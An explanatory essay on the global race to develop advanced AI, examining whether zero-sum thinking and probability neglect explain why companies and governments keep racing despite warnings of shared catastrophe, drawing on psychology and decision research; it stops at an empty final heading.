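# Zero-sum thinking and probability neglect in the global race to develop advanced AI

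## What the AI race is, and what the two biases are

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said their industry should slow down so safety work could catch up. President Donald Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

The AI race is the competition among companies, and between countries, to reach more capable AI first. Some of the front-runners warn that it could end in a disaster that harms every side, such as humans losing control of AI systems. There are several possible reasons they keep racing anyway, and one is psychological. The people in charge may believe that only one side can win when in fact both could gain or both could lose, an error usually called zero-sum thinking. They may also give too little weight to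 a disaster because it seems unlikely, which is usually called probability neglect. Both terms have fairly exact meanings, and much of the argument about the race depends on them.

### Who is competing, and for what

The term "AI race" refers to two contests. In the first, companies compete for revenue and investors' money. The main American competitors are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which has a large AI business. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing stock market debuts that could value them at many hundreds of billions of dollars, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", in which companies cut back on safety to keep up.

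In the second contest, the United States competes with China for military and political power. GZERO Media's *The high stakes of the global AI race* (2026) describes technology that "could reshape the global balance of power". Governments take part largely through the rules they set for companies. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump treats leadership in AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation to keep the lead.

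Companies and countries may also want to be first to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches capable humans at nearly all mental work) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds those humans). *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the view that a state should race, says that people who hold this view mainly care about any AI powerful enough to give a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, and care less about whether it meets a definition of AGI.

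Few people doubt that the companies are racing each other, but people disagree about whether the countries are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the race to AGI as, in practice, a race between companies headquartered mostly in the United States. Superville and Tang, however, describe the United States and China as the two countries leading the race. These statements can be reconciled, since a country can be among the leaders in AI capability without pursuing the same goal as American companies.

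The contests also affect each other. Amodei's plan for a slower pace has one step in which companies in democratic countries coordinate, and another in which democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He adds that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company head who wants to slow down apparently has to reassure both people worried about rival companies and people worried about China.

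### Zero-sum games, zero-sum thinking and zero-sum framing

In game theory, a game is any situation in which what each side gets also depends on what the others do. A game is zero-sum if one side's gains always equal the others' losses, so that the results add up to zero. A poker evening is zero-sum because the players can only win each other's money. Many situations are not zero-sum. Two countries can both get richer by trading, for example, or both be ruined by a war.

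The table shows one game of each kind. The numbers are invented, and each pair lists side A's result first, then side B's.

| What the two sides do | Zero-sum game | Game with shared gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | +3, +3 |
| A races, B holds back | +5, −5 | +5, −5 |
| A holds back, B races | −5, +5 | −5, +5 |
| Both race | 0, 0 | −4, −4 |

In the zero-sum game, no outcome is better than another for both sides, so they have nothing to bargain about. If B agrees to hold back, A gains what B loses. In the game with shared gains and losses, the sides have a strong common interest. If both race, they lose 4 each, perhaps because haste has made an accident likely, and if both hold back, they gain 3 each. An agreement to hold back instead of racing is therefore worth 7 to each side.

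The two middle rows, where one side races and the other does not, are the same in both games. Someone who thinks only about those rows will therefore mistake the game with shared gains and losses for a zero-sum one. Critics of the race say its leaders make roughly this mistake.

In both games, each side also does better by racing, whatever the other side does. In the game with shared gains and losses, a side that races gets +5 instead of +3 if the other holds back, and −4 instead of −5 if the other races. That game is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides end up worse off when both race than when both hold back. Racing by itself is therefore poor evidence of zero-sum thinking, since a leader who fully understands the shared losses may still race.

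The AI race is probably only partly zero-sum, and how much depends on the prize. Being first is zero-sum, since only one side can be first. Military superiority is close to zero-sum, because one side's superiority is the other's inferiority. Revenue is less so, as the market can grow. Medical advances are hardly zero-sum at all. Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a cure developed in one country would also work in others. A catastrophe would not be zero-sum either, because everyone would lose.

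How close the race is to zero-sum depends on how much being first is worth. *Against racing to AGI* argues that losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror" if AI does not bring a decisive advantage. If the runner-up can catch up a year later, the winner gains only a moderate advantage, and the two sides still have large shared stakes. If the winner can dominate everyone else permanently, the contest is much closer to zero-sum, and the two sides' main remaining common interest is avoiding a catastrophe along the way.

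Whether a contest is zero-sum is separate from what people believe about it and what they say about it in public. Zero-sum thinking is the belief that a situation is zero-sum, and that belief can be true. Zero-sum framing is publicly describing a situation as one that only one side can win, whatever the speaker believes. A politician who privately sees room for a deal may still tell voters that the country has to win, to raise money for research or to bargain from a stronger position. Conversely, a government determined to win may talk about cooperation.

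Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins frames the race as zero-sum. He may also believe that it is, but the remark alone doesn't show this. American politicians have framed the race in similar terms before. After the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a language model in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). Sputnik was the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, which Americans took as proof that they were falling behind.

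In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the Chinese state-run magazine *Beijing Review*, Liang (2026) framed the contest differently, asking whether the leading technological powers can learn to compete and cooperate without letting their rivalry harden into domination. The article is not evidence that China's leaders reject zero-sum thinking, just as Schumer's speech is not evidence that every senator accepts it. A country that is behind or short of advanced chips has its own reasons to prefer that nobody call the contest a race.

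However, describing the contest as a race can change it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the possibility that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to do so if American talk of a race takes hold. A belief that was false at first would then become true, or at least truer, because people acted on it. This makes the belief harder to test against the facts, since its believers may have helped create them.

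### Expected value and the two forms of probability neglect

The standard way to weigh an uncertain outcome is to multiply the size of the gain or loss by its probability, which gives its expected value. A 2% chance of losing 1,000 counts as a loss of 20 (0.02 × 1,000). If an action has several possible outcomes, its expected value is the sum of theirs.

Suppose a project brings a sure gain of 15 and carries a 2% risk of losing 1,000. Its expected value is 15 − 20 = −5, so by this standard one should turn it down. If the sure gain is 30, the expected value is +10, and one should go ahead. Someone who treats the 2% as zero sees a gain of 15 in the first project and accepts it. Someone who treats the 2% as certain sees a loss of 970 in the second and refuses it. Both make the mistake of ignoring how likely the loss is.

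The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named the mistake in *Probability Neglect* (2002). He was mainly interested in exaggerated fear. When a possible harm arouses strong emotions, he argued, people focus on the harm and pay little attention to how likely it is. For example, after an air crash that many suspect was terrorism, some travellers refuse to fly even though they accept that the risk is very small. This form of probability neglect can be called fixation, which means reacting to a vivid worst case as if it were certain, however unlikely it is. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) describe how fixation leads people to overreact in harmful ways and to overestimate what precautions will achieve.

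The opposite form of probability neglect is dismissal, which means treating a small probability of disaster as if it were zero. Sunstein's essay gives it less space. He observed that people tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe", and stop thinking about a risk once they have decided it is safe, even when the danger over a lifetime is far from trivial. His short article after Hurricane Sandy, *Worst-Case Scenarios* in The New Republic, discusses people who ignore official warnings. Some are unrealistically optimistic about themselves, some remember earlier alarms that came to nothing, and some dismiss the worst case because it is so unpleasant to think about. Sunstein adds that this complacency can spread through a group whose members keep telling each other that nothing can go badly wrong.

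Dismissing a risk and fixating on it push in opposite directions. A leader who dismisses the chance of catastrophe will build too fast, and one who fixates on it will give up worthwhile benefits. But the race involves more than one feared outcome. An American official may fear both Chinese dominance and a loss of control over AI. If the official fixates on Chinese dominance and dismisses loss of control, both forms of neglect push towards racing. If the official does the reverse, both push towards stopping. Accusing someone of probability neglect therefore tells us little unless we know which outcome is meant and whether the person is dismissing it or fixating on it.

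Hope, like fear, can make people neglect probability. Sunstein's example is the lottery, where people picture winning so vividly that they neglect the odds. An executive who pictures a world without disease, or a company worth more than any other, might do the same and so overrate the chance of achieving it safely.

### When a judgment counts as a bias

A bias is a systematic departure from what the evidence and the person's own aims support. "Systematic" means that the errors repeatedly lean the same way, so a single bad forecast is not enough to show a bias. The definition includes the person's own aims because people want different things, and a choice is not biased just because someone else dislikes it.

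Four hypothetical leaders are deciding whether to speed up development. Two of them put the chance of catastrophe at 2%. One thinks the benefits outweigh the risk and goes ahead, while the other disagrees and holds back. They differ over values, and neither is necessarily biased. The third leader also says 2% when asked but plans as if the figure were zero, which is dismissal. The fourth has studied the matter and puts the chance at one in a million. This estimate may be badly wrong, but the leader is using it, so the dispute is about evidence, not probability neglect. If the estimate is low because a higher one would be inconvenient, the leader is biased, but the bias is motivated reasoning, one of the causes of complacency in Sunstein's article. A leader who knowingly runs a risk that will fall mostly on other people may deserve blame, but for their aims rather than for a bias.

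Caution is not a bias either. Sunstein grants that somebody might pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900, though the expected loss is only 90 cents. But paying the same $100 when the chance is 1 in 100,000, and the expected loss is under a cent, would be a serious problem. Someone shows probability neglect when the probability changes a great deal and their decision hardly changes. This is hard to detect in a president or a chief executive, because we usually see them make one decision under one set of odds.

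Sunstein also allows that an individual can sensibly treat a very small risk as zero, because nobody can keep track of every remote danger. Regulators can't do the same, because they have to consider everyone exposed to the risk. A risk of 1 in 500,000 is hardly worth one person's attention, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them can be expected to come to harm. People who make decisions about advanced AI have the same reason as regulators to take small risks seriously, and perhaps a stronger one, because a catastrophe would harm many people at once.

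Sunstein's other allowance is for cases where nobody can assign a probability. He writes that people "might do well to focus on the worst case", that is, to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Loss of control over a superintelligence may be such a case, since there are no earlier instances from which to estimate a probability. If so, what looks like fixation could be a reasonable policy. But applying the rule requires deciding which outcome is worst. Someone who thinks a rival's permanent dominance would be worse than a catastrophe will use the rule to defend racing, while someone with the opposite ranking will use it to defend a halt.

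Zero-sum thinking likewise counts as a bias only where it is mistaken and the available evidence should have corrected it. Whether it is mistaken about AI depends largely on whether a decisive advantage is possible, which is a question more about technology and strategy than about psychology.

### Four explanations of the race

People explain the AI race in four ways, and more than one can be true. The first is that leaders misjudge their situation by treating a contest with shared gains and losses as zero-sum and giving too little weight to a catastrophe that seems unlikely. The second is that incentives alone produce the race, since a company or country that sees the danger clearly still loses ground if it holds back while its rivals do not. The third is that the contest is real and worth winning, because the winner may gain a decisive advantage and it matters a great deal who that is.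 The fourth is that the race, especially between the United States and China, is largely a story promoted by those who gain from it.

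## The case that zero-sum thinking drives the race

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI plan, titled *Winning the AI Race*. The former US diplomat Max Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, objects that this race has no finish line. The space race had milestones, such as reaching orbit and landing on the moon, and everyone could see who reached them first. AI improves continuously, and researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI, so whoever leads this year may not lead for long. On this view, the plan treats AI as a prize that one country will win, when many countries could share the benefits.

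There is a mistake to explain only if Scott is right about the prize. In that case, many capable people have made the same mistake. One explanation comes from psychology experiments, in which people often treat a plentiful good as scarce, even after living for years under rules that make it plentiful.

### Seeing a fixed prize where there is none

The University of Guelph in Canada forbids instructors from limiting how many high grades they give. A student's grade depends only on the quality of the work, so everyone in a course can get an A. In *Zero-sum bias*, Meegan (2010) told 556 Guelph students about a course of 20 people in which 19 had already given a graded presentation. The students saw those 19 grades and predicted the twentieth. Half saw grades spread evenly around the middle, and half saw mostly high grades.

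A run of high grades suggests an easy task or a generous instructor, so the last presenter will probably do well too. Many students predicted a low grade instead, because they seemed to think the good grades had run out. Meegan's test statistics imply that 66 of the 278 students who saw mostly high grades predicted a D or an F, compared with 12 of the 278 who saw the even spread.

The error ran in only one direction. In a second experiment, with 308 students, a run of low grades did not lead people to expect a high one. Meegan concludes that people are more alert to what they may lose when others gain than to what they may gain when others lose. In a third experiment, 368 students saw mostly high grades, and half of them first read a reminder of the university's grading policy. Of those who read the reminder, 14 out of 184 predicted a D or an F, compared with 41 out of 184 of those who did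 not.

These results are weaker evidence that zero-sum thinking drives the race than they first appear. Half of the students who saw mostly high grades still predicted an A or a B for the last presenter. If one paragraph about the rules removes most of the error, it is a little hard to see how the same error could survive for years in a government with thousands of analysts.

Research on negotiation has produced a similar result. Two people bargaining over a contract can both come out ahead if one cares more about the price and the other about the delivery date, because each can give way on what matters less. In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) found that most negotiators start out expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own, which psychologists call the fixed-pie assumption. Most of those who corrected it did so within the first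 few minutes, and they earned more than those who learned later. A substantial number failed to notice when both parties wanted exactly the same thing, and so settled for a worse deal than they could have had. In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie report that the assumption also shows up in what negotiators say while thinking aloud, and that many drop it as the talks proceed, which governments that hardly talk to each other about AI have little chance to do.

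*Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Johnson, Zhang and Keil, 2018) tested an even simpler case. In the study, 86 people considered twelve everyday exchanges, such as Sally paying Tony $30 for a shirt, and rated whether each party was better or worse off afterwards. Sally and Tony both trade voluntarily, so an economist would say that both gain. Yet 88% of the participants judged that at least one of the twelve exchanges produced no overall gain.

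That figure overstates how common the belief was, because doubting just one of the twelve exchanges was enough to count. On average, participants doubted between three and four. More than half of those were swaps, such as one fast-food hamburger for another, where one could plausibly think that nobody gains much. The purchases are more telling, because participants thought buyers lost about five times as often as sellers did, as if they ignored the value of what the buyer received. The detailed results in *Win–Win Denial* (2021) show that when a man paid $33,000 for a Toyota, 52% thought both sides gained and about 40% thought the dealer gained at the buyer's expense. In *Losers and winners*, Jauernig and Brea Martínez-Collado found that Americans mostly judge exchanges this way, whether the item is an ordinary good or a kidney.

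When Johnson and colleagues gave a reason for each exchange, the share of people who doubted at least one fell from 88% to 41%. An empty reason, such as Sally wanting the shirt, worked just as well (39%). The participants apparently had not thought about the exchange from the buyer's side until prompted. An official who never asks what a rival government wants from AI could make the same mistake.

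### When the belief appears, and in whom

*The psychology of zero-sum beliefs* (Davidai and Tepper, 2023) reviewed this research and concluded that such beliefs arise when people feel threatened, think something is scarce, or do not think the matter through. All three conditions could apply to the AI race. American officials see China as a threat, advanced chips are in short supply, and people in a hurry have less time to think.

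Roberts and Davidai (2022), in *The psychology of asymmetric zero-sum beliefs*, found that people tend to believe others gain at their expense but not that they gain at others' expense. This held across several settings, including international relations. Davidai and Tepper report that Americans often think China gains at America's expense, but are less inclined to think it gains at the expense of countries in which they have no stake. Americans became less inclined to see the relationship with China as zero-sum when researchers assured them that their country had the advantage.

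This last result fits poorly with Trump's "whoever wins AI wins", since he also said the United States was ahead. If a feeling of threat produces zero-sum thinking, a president confident of the lead should show less of it. Trump may be less confident than he sounds, or the remark may have had some other purpose.

The number of competitors matters too. Kern, Brett and colleagues (2020) argue in *The "fixed" pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations* that people who negotiate with several parties start with a weaker fixed-pie assumption than people who face only one. Politicians usually describe the contest between countries as one between two sides, while several companies compete to build the most capable models. Zero-sum thinking should therefore be stronger about China than among the companies. But the companies race at least as hard as the countries, which suggests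 that they have reasons other than zero-sum thinking.

Some people are also more inclined to zero-sum thinking than others, whatever the subject. For *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (2026), Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues surveyed about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023, asking how far they agreed with four statements. Each said that when one group gains, another generally loses. The groups were ethnic groups, citizens and non-citizens, income classes, and countries that trade with each other. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others (the correlations ran from 0.29 to 0.57), so the economists treat the answers as signs of a general outlook and combine them into a single score.

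Family history helps explain the score. People whose families' incomes had risen over the generations were less zero-sum, as were immigrants and their children and grandchildren. Black Americans whose ancestors had been enslaved were more zero-sum than other Black Americans. In a separate survey covering 72 countries, people who had lived through strong economic growth in their first 20 years were less zero-sum as adults. Chinoy and colleagues think people learn from their own or their family's experience whether one person can do well without another doing badly.

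By this measure, AI leaders seem unlikely to be especially zero-sum. The poorest respondents were more zero-sum than richer ones, and the young more than the old. The heads of AI companies are very rich and have spent their careers in a growing industry, and most senior politicians are well past middle age. Party affiliation doesn't explain much about who promotes the race either. Republicans scored lower than Democrats on average, yet a Republican administration wrote *Winning the AI Race*, and Senator Schumer, a Democrat, told the Senate about AI's "Sputnik moment".

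So if AI leaders do think in zero-sum terms, the cause is more likely a belief about this particular contest, brought on by a feeling of threat, than a general outlook on life. Davidai and Tepper distinguish beliefs about one domain from a general zero-sum mindset, and say that the domain-specific beliefs usually change more easily.

### From belief to racing

A belief that only one country can win would first affect how an official reads news about the rival. When DeepSeek released its model, American companies gained something too, because they could download it and build on it. American politicians talked about the release almost entirely as a loss. Part of the loss was real, since the release showed that the American lead was smaller than many had assumed. Zero-sum thinking would explain why so few people counted the gain.

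The official will also judge what the rival thinks. Across twelve studies with a total of 2,615 participants, *Second order zero sum misbeliefs* (2025) finds that people overestimate how zero-sum other people's beliefs are, partly because they picture others as purely self-interested. An American official who sees room for a deal on AI may therefore assume that nobody in Beijing does, and a Chinese official may assume the same about Washington. Each could then prepare for a hostile rival even though neither believes the contest is zero-sum.

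In *War or Peace?*, Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017) studied how people act on such expectations. They paid students in the United States, China and Japan to play a game in pairs, each player knowing only the other's nationality. In the American version, both players received $14 if neither pressed a red button. If one pressed it, that player got $12 and the other got nothing. Pressing costs money, so a selfish player has reason to press only if they fear the other will press first.

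In all three countries, students who expected more foreigners to press were more likely to press too. Japanese students who saw relations with the other country as more competitive also pressed more often. The American students, however, pressed at almost the same rate whether they faced an American, a Chinese or a Japanese player. Most of the players who pressed seem to have acted in self-defence. More than half of them switched when they were offered a blue button that cost both players the same small amount.

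In a second study, 127 American adults watched a CNN interview that described economic ties with China as either good or bad for the United States. Those who saw the negative interview then pressed the button against Chinese players 13 percentage points more often than against Japanese players. Among those who saw the positive interview, the gap was 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.067), so the study is only weak evidence that zero-sum beliefs can lead to pre-emptive action.

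A rival may also offer a deal, but people tend to think less of a concession because an opponent made it, a habit known as reactive devaluation. The psychologists Stillinger, Epelbaum, Keltner and Ross demonstrated it during the Cold War by asking passers-by in the San Francisco area about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. Among those who believed the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 44% of those who believed it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, point out that talks fail if neither side makes concessions, but a concession loses value as soon as someone makes it.

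Zero-sum thinking makes officials more likely to distrust a proposal because a rival made it, since the two sides in a zero-sum game have nothing to bargain about. If China proposed a limit on the size of new AI models, an American official who thought this way would take the proposal as proof that the limit favoured China. Some suspicion is sensible, because a government knows its own weaknesses better than outsiders do and will tend to propose terms that suit it. The source of an offer is therefore evidence about its content, but it is a mistake to judge the offer by its source alone without reading the terms.

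Finally, people who see the AI race as a zero-sum game overlook losses that both sides would share, such as a catastrophe. The closest laboratory parallel is the group of negotiators who failed to notice that they and the other party wanted the same thing. Avoiding a loss of control over AI is also a shared interest. This part of the explanation fits politicians who talk only about winning, but it fits the heads of AI companies poorly, because several of them, including Amodei, publicly warn about disasters that would harm everyone.

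No experiment has followed the same people from the belief that a contest is zero-sum to the decision to race, and one line of research suggests that the belief can discourage competition. According to *The fear of conflict leads people to systematically avoid potentially valuable zero-sum situations*, people tend to avoid zero-sum contests when they have a choice, because they dislike conflict. In a zero-sum lottery, this reluctance weakened as the expected winnings rose. Believing that a contest is zero-sum is therefore not enough to make someone enter it. The prize also has to look very large, or the person has to feel unable to leave. Many people in AI would say that both are true of their situation.

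### Biases that favour hawks

Daniel Kahneman, who won a Nobel prize for work on the psychology of judgment, and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon made a broader argument in *Why Hawks Win* (2007). They listed the biases psychologists had documented over several decades and asked how each would affect a leader choosing between confrontation and compromise. They concluded that all of them favoured the hawks, the advisers who prefer confrontation.

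Reactive devaluation was on the list, as was overconfidence, which leads both sides in a conflict to expect victory. Leaders also tend to see hostility in actions a rival takes out of fear, while assuming that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. People will also gamble to avoid a certain loss. Most would rather take a 90% chance of losing $1,000 than lose $890 for sure, although the gamble's expected loss is larger ($900).

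The preference for gambling may be the most relevant to AI. A leader convinced that slowing down means certain defeat by China will see a choice between a sure loss and a gamble that may end in catastrophe but offers some chance of losing nothing. A leader who expected to lose only a few months of advantage by slowing down would be much less tempted to gamble.

Kahneman and Renshon acknowledged that hawks are sometimes right, as the British hawks of the 1930s were about Hitler. But their argument relies on counting biases, which doesn't show how strong each one is, and the list depends on which biases psychologists happened to study. The fixation on vivid disasters that Sunstein describes can make people too cautious about a new technology. Kahneman and Renshon were also writing about war, where someone usually has to decide on confrontation, whereas an AI company that makes no decision will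 normally keep building.

### The opposite mistake

The philosopher Stefan Schubert, in *Positive sum-bias*, accepts that people see zero-sum contests where there are none, but argues that they also overlook real ones. His examples include grade inflation. When a teacher raises one student's grade, every other student's chances fall very slightly, because employers compare candidates. Schubert reckons that these small losses add up to roughly what the one student gains, though the higher grade seems to harm nobody. Similarly, donors who give to one cause easily forget that the same money can no longer go to another. Schubert would be surprised if all our mistakes were in one direction, and suspects that we hear more about zero-sum bias because people like being told that they have more interests in common than they thought.

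Schubert's first example bears directly on Meegan's experiment. Grades at Guelph are unlimited, but the jobs they help students get are limited, and Meegan calls grades the currency with which students buy access to careers. The students were right that another student's A could hurt their job prospects, but they were still wrong about the next grade, because a shortage of jobs does not make an instructor mark more harshly.

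AI has the same two layers. Any number of countries can have capable models, and a better model in one country does not make another country's model worse. But if the models matter mainly for military superiority, a critic of zero-sum thinking who looks only at the models may be the one who is mistaken. Meegan warned that publicity about zero-sum bias could lead people to dismiss correct zero-sum judgments. The experiments cannot show which kind of mistake anyone is making about AI, because that depends on the value of what countries are competing for.

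Competition may not remove leaders who misjudge the contest. In the mathematical model in *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* (Gavrilets and Seabright, 2025), accurate beliefs displace inaccurate ones when people meet at random. Inaccurate beliefs can survive when people conform to those around them or deal mostly with others who think as they do. Senior officials and technology executives hardly meet people at random, so inaccurate beliefs about the contest could last among them.

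### From students and the public to leaders

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students, online volunteers and members of the public. Presidents and chief executives have more experience, better information and advisers whose job is to disagree with them. Davidai and Tepper report that people with relevant knowledge are less prone to zero-sum beliefs, as are negotiators who have to explain their reasoning. Both findings suggest that leaders should be less prone to these beliefs than students are.

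The political scientist Joshua Kertzer tested the assumption that elites think differently from the public. He collected 26 studies, each of which ran the same experiment on the public and on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The studies measured the effects of 162 treatments, or changes to a scenario or question. Elites and the public responded differently to only 19 of them, about 12%. He also compared the two groups' answers to 1,504 foreign policy questions asked between 1975 and 2018. After he adjusted for characteristics such as age and education, their views were closely aligned, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.90. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), attributes many of the gaps in attitudes to "basic compositional differences" and not to expertise.

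Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found a problem with using this result to apply the student experiments to leaders. They set aside 23 treatments that were placebos or otherwise unsuitable. Of the remaining 139, only 28 had a clear effect on the public and only 30 on elites. When a treatment affects neither group, the two look alike even if they think differently. Elites and the public responded differently to 43% of the treatments that affected the public and 63% of those that affected elites. These percentages rest on few cases and probably exaggerate the gap, because selecting treatments that worked on one group makes it more likely that the other group will differ.

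Another result from Guntermann and Lenz better supports the psychological explanation. When they left out the treatments that tested well-established psychological biases, the share of remaining treatments showing a clear difference between elites and the public rose from 23% to 30%, so the two groups must have been more alike on those biases than on other matters. In five experiments, Curtis Bram of the University of Texas at Dallas found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party in power. These findings suggest that people in high office share ordinary faults. Jing and colleagues assume this when they suggest that the fear they saw in their button game also affects the people who make foreign policy, though they did not test any.

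None of these studies measured zero-sum beliefs among the people who make decisions about AI. Davidai and Tepper say only that such beliefs among key decision-makers "might" have larger consequences for society, and Scott, who blames zero-sum thinking for American policy, cites no measurement of what American officials believe. The claim that zero-sum thinking drives the race is therefore an inference from how other people behave in other situations. Researchers have already asked Americans whether "a stronger Chinese economy means a weaker US economy" and could easily ask the same about AI, but it would be much harder to get a president or the head of an AI company to answer candidly.

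## The case that leaders neglect unlikely catastrophes

Leaders may understand that a catastrophe would hurt every side and still race because the catastrophe seems too unlikely to plan for. This other half of the psychological explanation holds only if people tend to dismiss small risks of disaster, yet the best-known research on probability neglect is mostly about people who worry too much about small risks.

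### Fixation on a vivid outcome

The clearest evidence of fixation in Sunstein's 2002 paper is an experiment from Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). Some people imagined a study in which they might receive a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others imagined one in which they might lose $20. Everyone then said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The table gives the median payments.

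| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People facing the cash loss paid far more to avoid it when it was far more likely, but those facing the shock paid only $3 more to avoid a near-certain shock than to avoid a remote chance of one.

Nobody received a shock. Different people answered the 1% and 99% questions, so no single person called the two risks nearly equal. The $20 loss also has an obvious dollar value, while a shock does not, so some of the people who offered $7 may have had no idea what avoiding a shock is worth.

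Other experiments found similar results. Sunstein cites research comparing nuclear waste, which outrages people, with radon, a natural radioactive gas that doesn't. People responded to a 1-in-100,000 risk from nuclear waste just as they did to a 1-in-1,000,000 risk. Outrage raised their sense of threat about as much as a 4,000-fold increase in risk.

Sunstein's own test was less conclusive. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description, the average answer rose from $71 to $194 when the risk was ten times higher. With a gruesome description, it rose from $133 to $241. The gruesome description seemed to weaken the effect of probability, as Sunstein had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant.

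People can also act on probabilities that barely affect how afraid they feel. In a study of risky investments, the probability of a loss affected the prices people would pay but had little effect on how much worry they reported. How frightened or calm a leader sounds may therefore not show whether they are weighing the odds.

### Dismissal of a rare loss

Some of the same research contains evidence that people dismiss small risks. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 50,000 trips, however, the risk adds up to about 1 in 80.

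*Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) reports both mistakes in one experiment. Subjects bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%, where one group of subjects bid nothing and another bid much more than the expected loss of 4 cents. McClelland and colleagues then raised the loss to $40 and ran 50 rounds at 1%, and the split persisted. The subjects could not have learned much from experience, because a 1% loss has about a 60% chance of never happening in 50 rounds.

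An average would hide this split. If half the subjects bid nothing and half bid eight times the expected loss, the average subject would look moderately cautious, even though no actual subject was. The people who run governments and AI companies could be split in the same way.

The pattern also appears when the stakes are large. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an insurance experiment with large sums and very small probabilities, in which many people would pay nothing for insurance and many others would pay a surprising amount. When the probabilities were vague, fewer people refused to pay, and the rest offered more. This is a problem for the view that leaders dismiss the danger from AI, because nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe with any precision. If leaders respond as the participants did, that vagueness should make them more cautious.

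Psychologists have long suspected that people ignore risks whose probability falls below some threshold. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, and offers such a threshold as one of two possible explanations. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, add that individuals may sensibly ignore a remote risk because finding out its true probability takes time and effort, which may outweigh the benefit of insurance.

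That excuse suits a homeowner better than a government, which can easily afford to investigate. But people in charge may not do so. Sunstein mentions a study in which people making hypothetical management decisions rarely asked for any figures on probability. He expects markets to correct some of this neglect, since a few attentive buyers and sellers can move prices for everyone. Markets could hardly correct the neglect of a catastrophe that would leave no insurers to pay claims.

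### How much weight a small probability gets

Prospect theory, the leading psychological account of how people choose between risks, seems to rule out dismissal altogether. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 25 graduate students a long series of choices between gambles and sure amounts of money. From the answers they worked out how heavily people weigh a stated probability. For losses, their formula is

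w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight it gets in the decision. The parameter δ (delta) controls how far the two differ, and they are equal when δ is 1. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of δ for losses was 0.69.

For a 1% chance of a loss, 0.01^0.69 is about 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69 is about 0.9931. They add up to 1.0348, and raising that to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.0508. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives 0.0397, so people treat a 1% chance of a loss as if it were about 4%.

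By the same formula, people treat a 10% chance as about 17%, and a 90% chance as only 77%. The second figure helps explain the tendency Kahneman and Renshon described, in which people gamble to avoid a certain loss. They give the likely loss too little weight, so the slim chance of escaping it looks better than it is.

The 4% is only a rough guide, since Tversky and Kahneman are confident in their formula only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. In their raw results, the median student thought a 1% chance of losing $400 was as bad as a sure loss of $14, which is 3.5 times the expected loss, but a 1% chance of losing $200 was only as bad as a sure loss of $3, or 1.5 times the expected loss. Three of the 25 students mostly preferred to gamble on unlikely losses, so even this small group probably included some people inclined to dismiss them.

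Fixation is much stronger than prospect theory's formula predicts. By that formula, a 99% chance of a loss should weigh about 24 times as much as a 1% chance. Rottenstreich and Hsee's subjects offered 18 times as much to avoid the likelier cash loss, which is not far off, but less than 1.5 times as much to avoid the likelier electric shock. Sunstein and Zeckhauser note that nothing in prospect theory suggests the weights should change so dramatically with the kind of risk.

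It is harder to explain why leaders would dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe. If people give a 1% risk four times the weight it deserves, we would expect leaders to be too cautious about such a catastrophe and to race more slowly than they would if they maximized expected value.

### Description and experience

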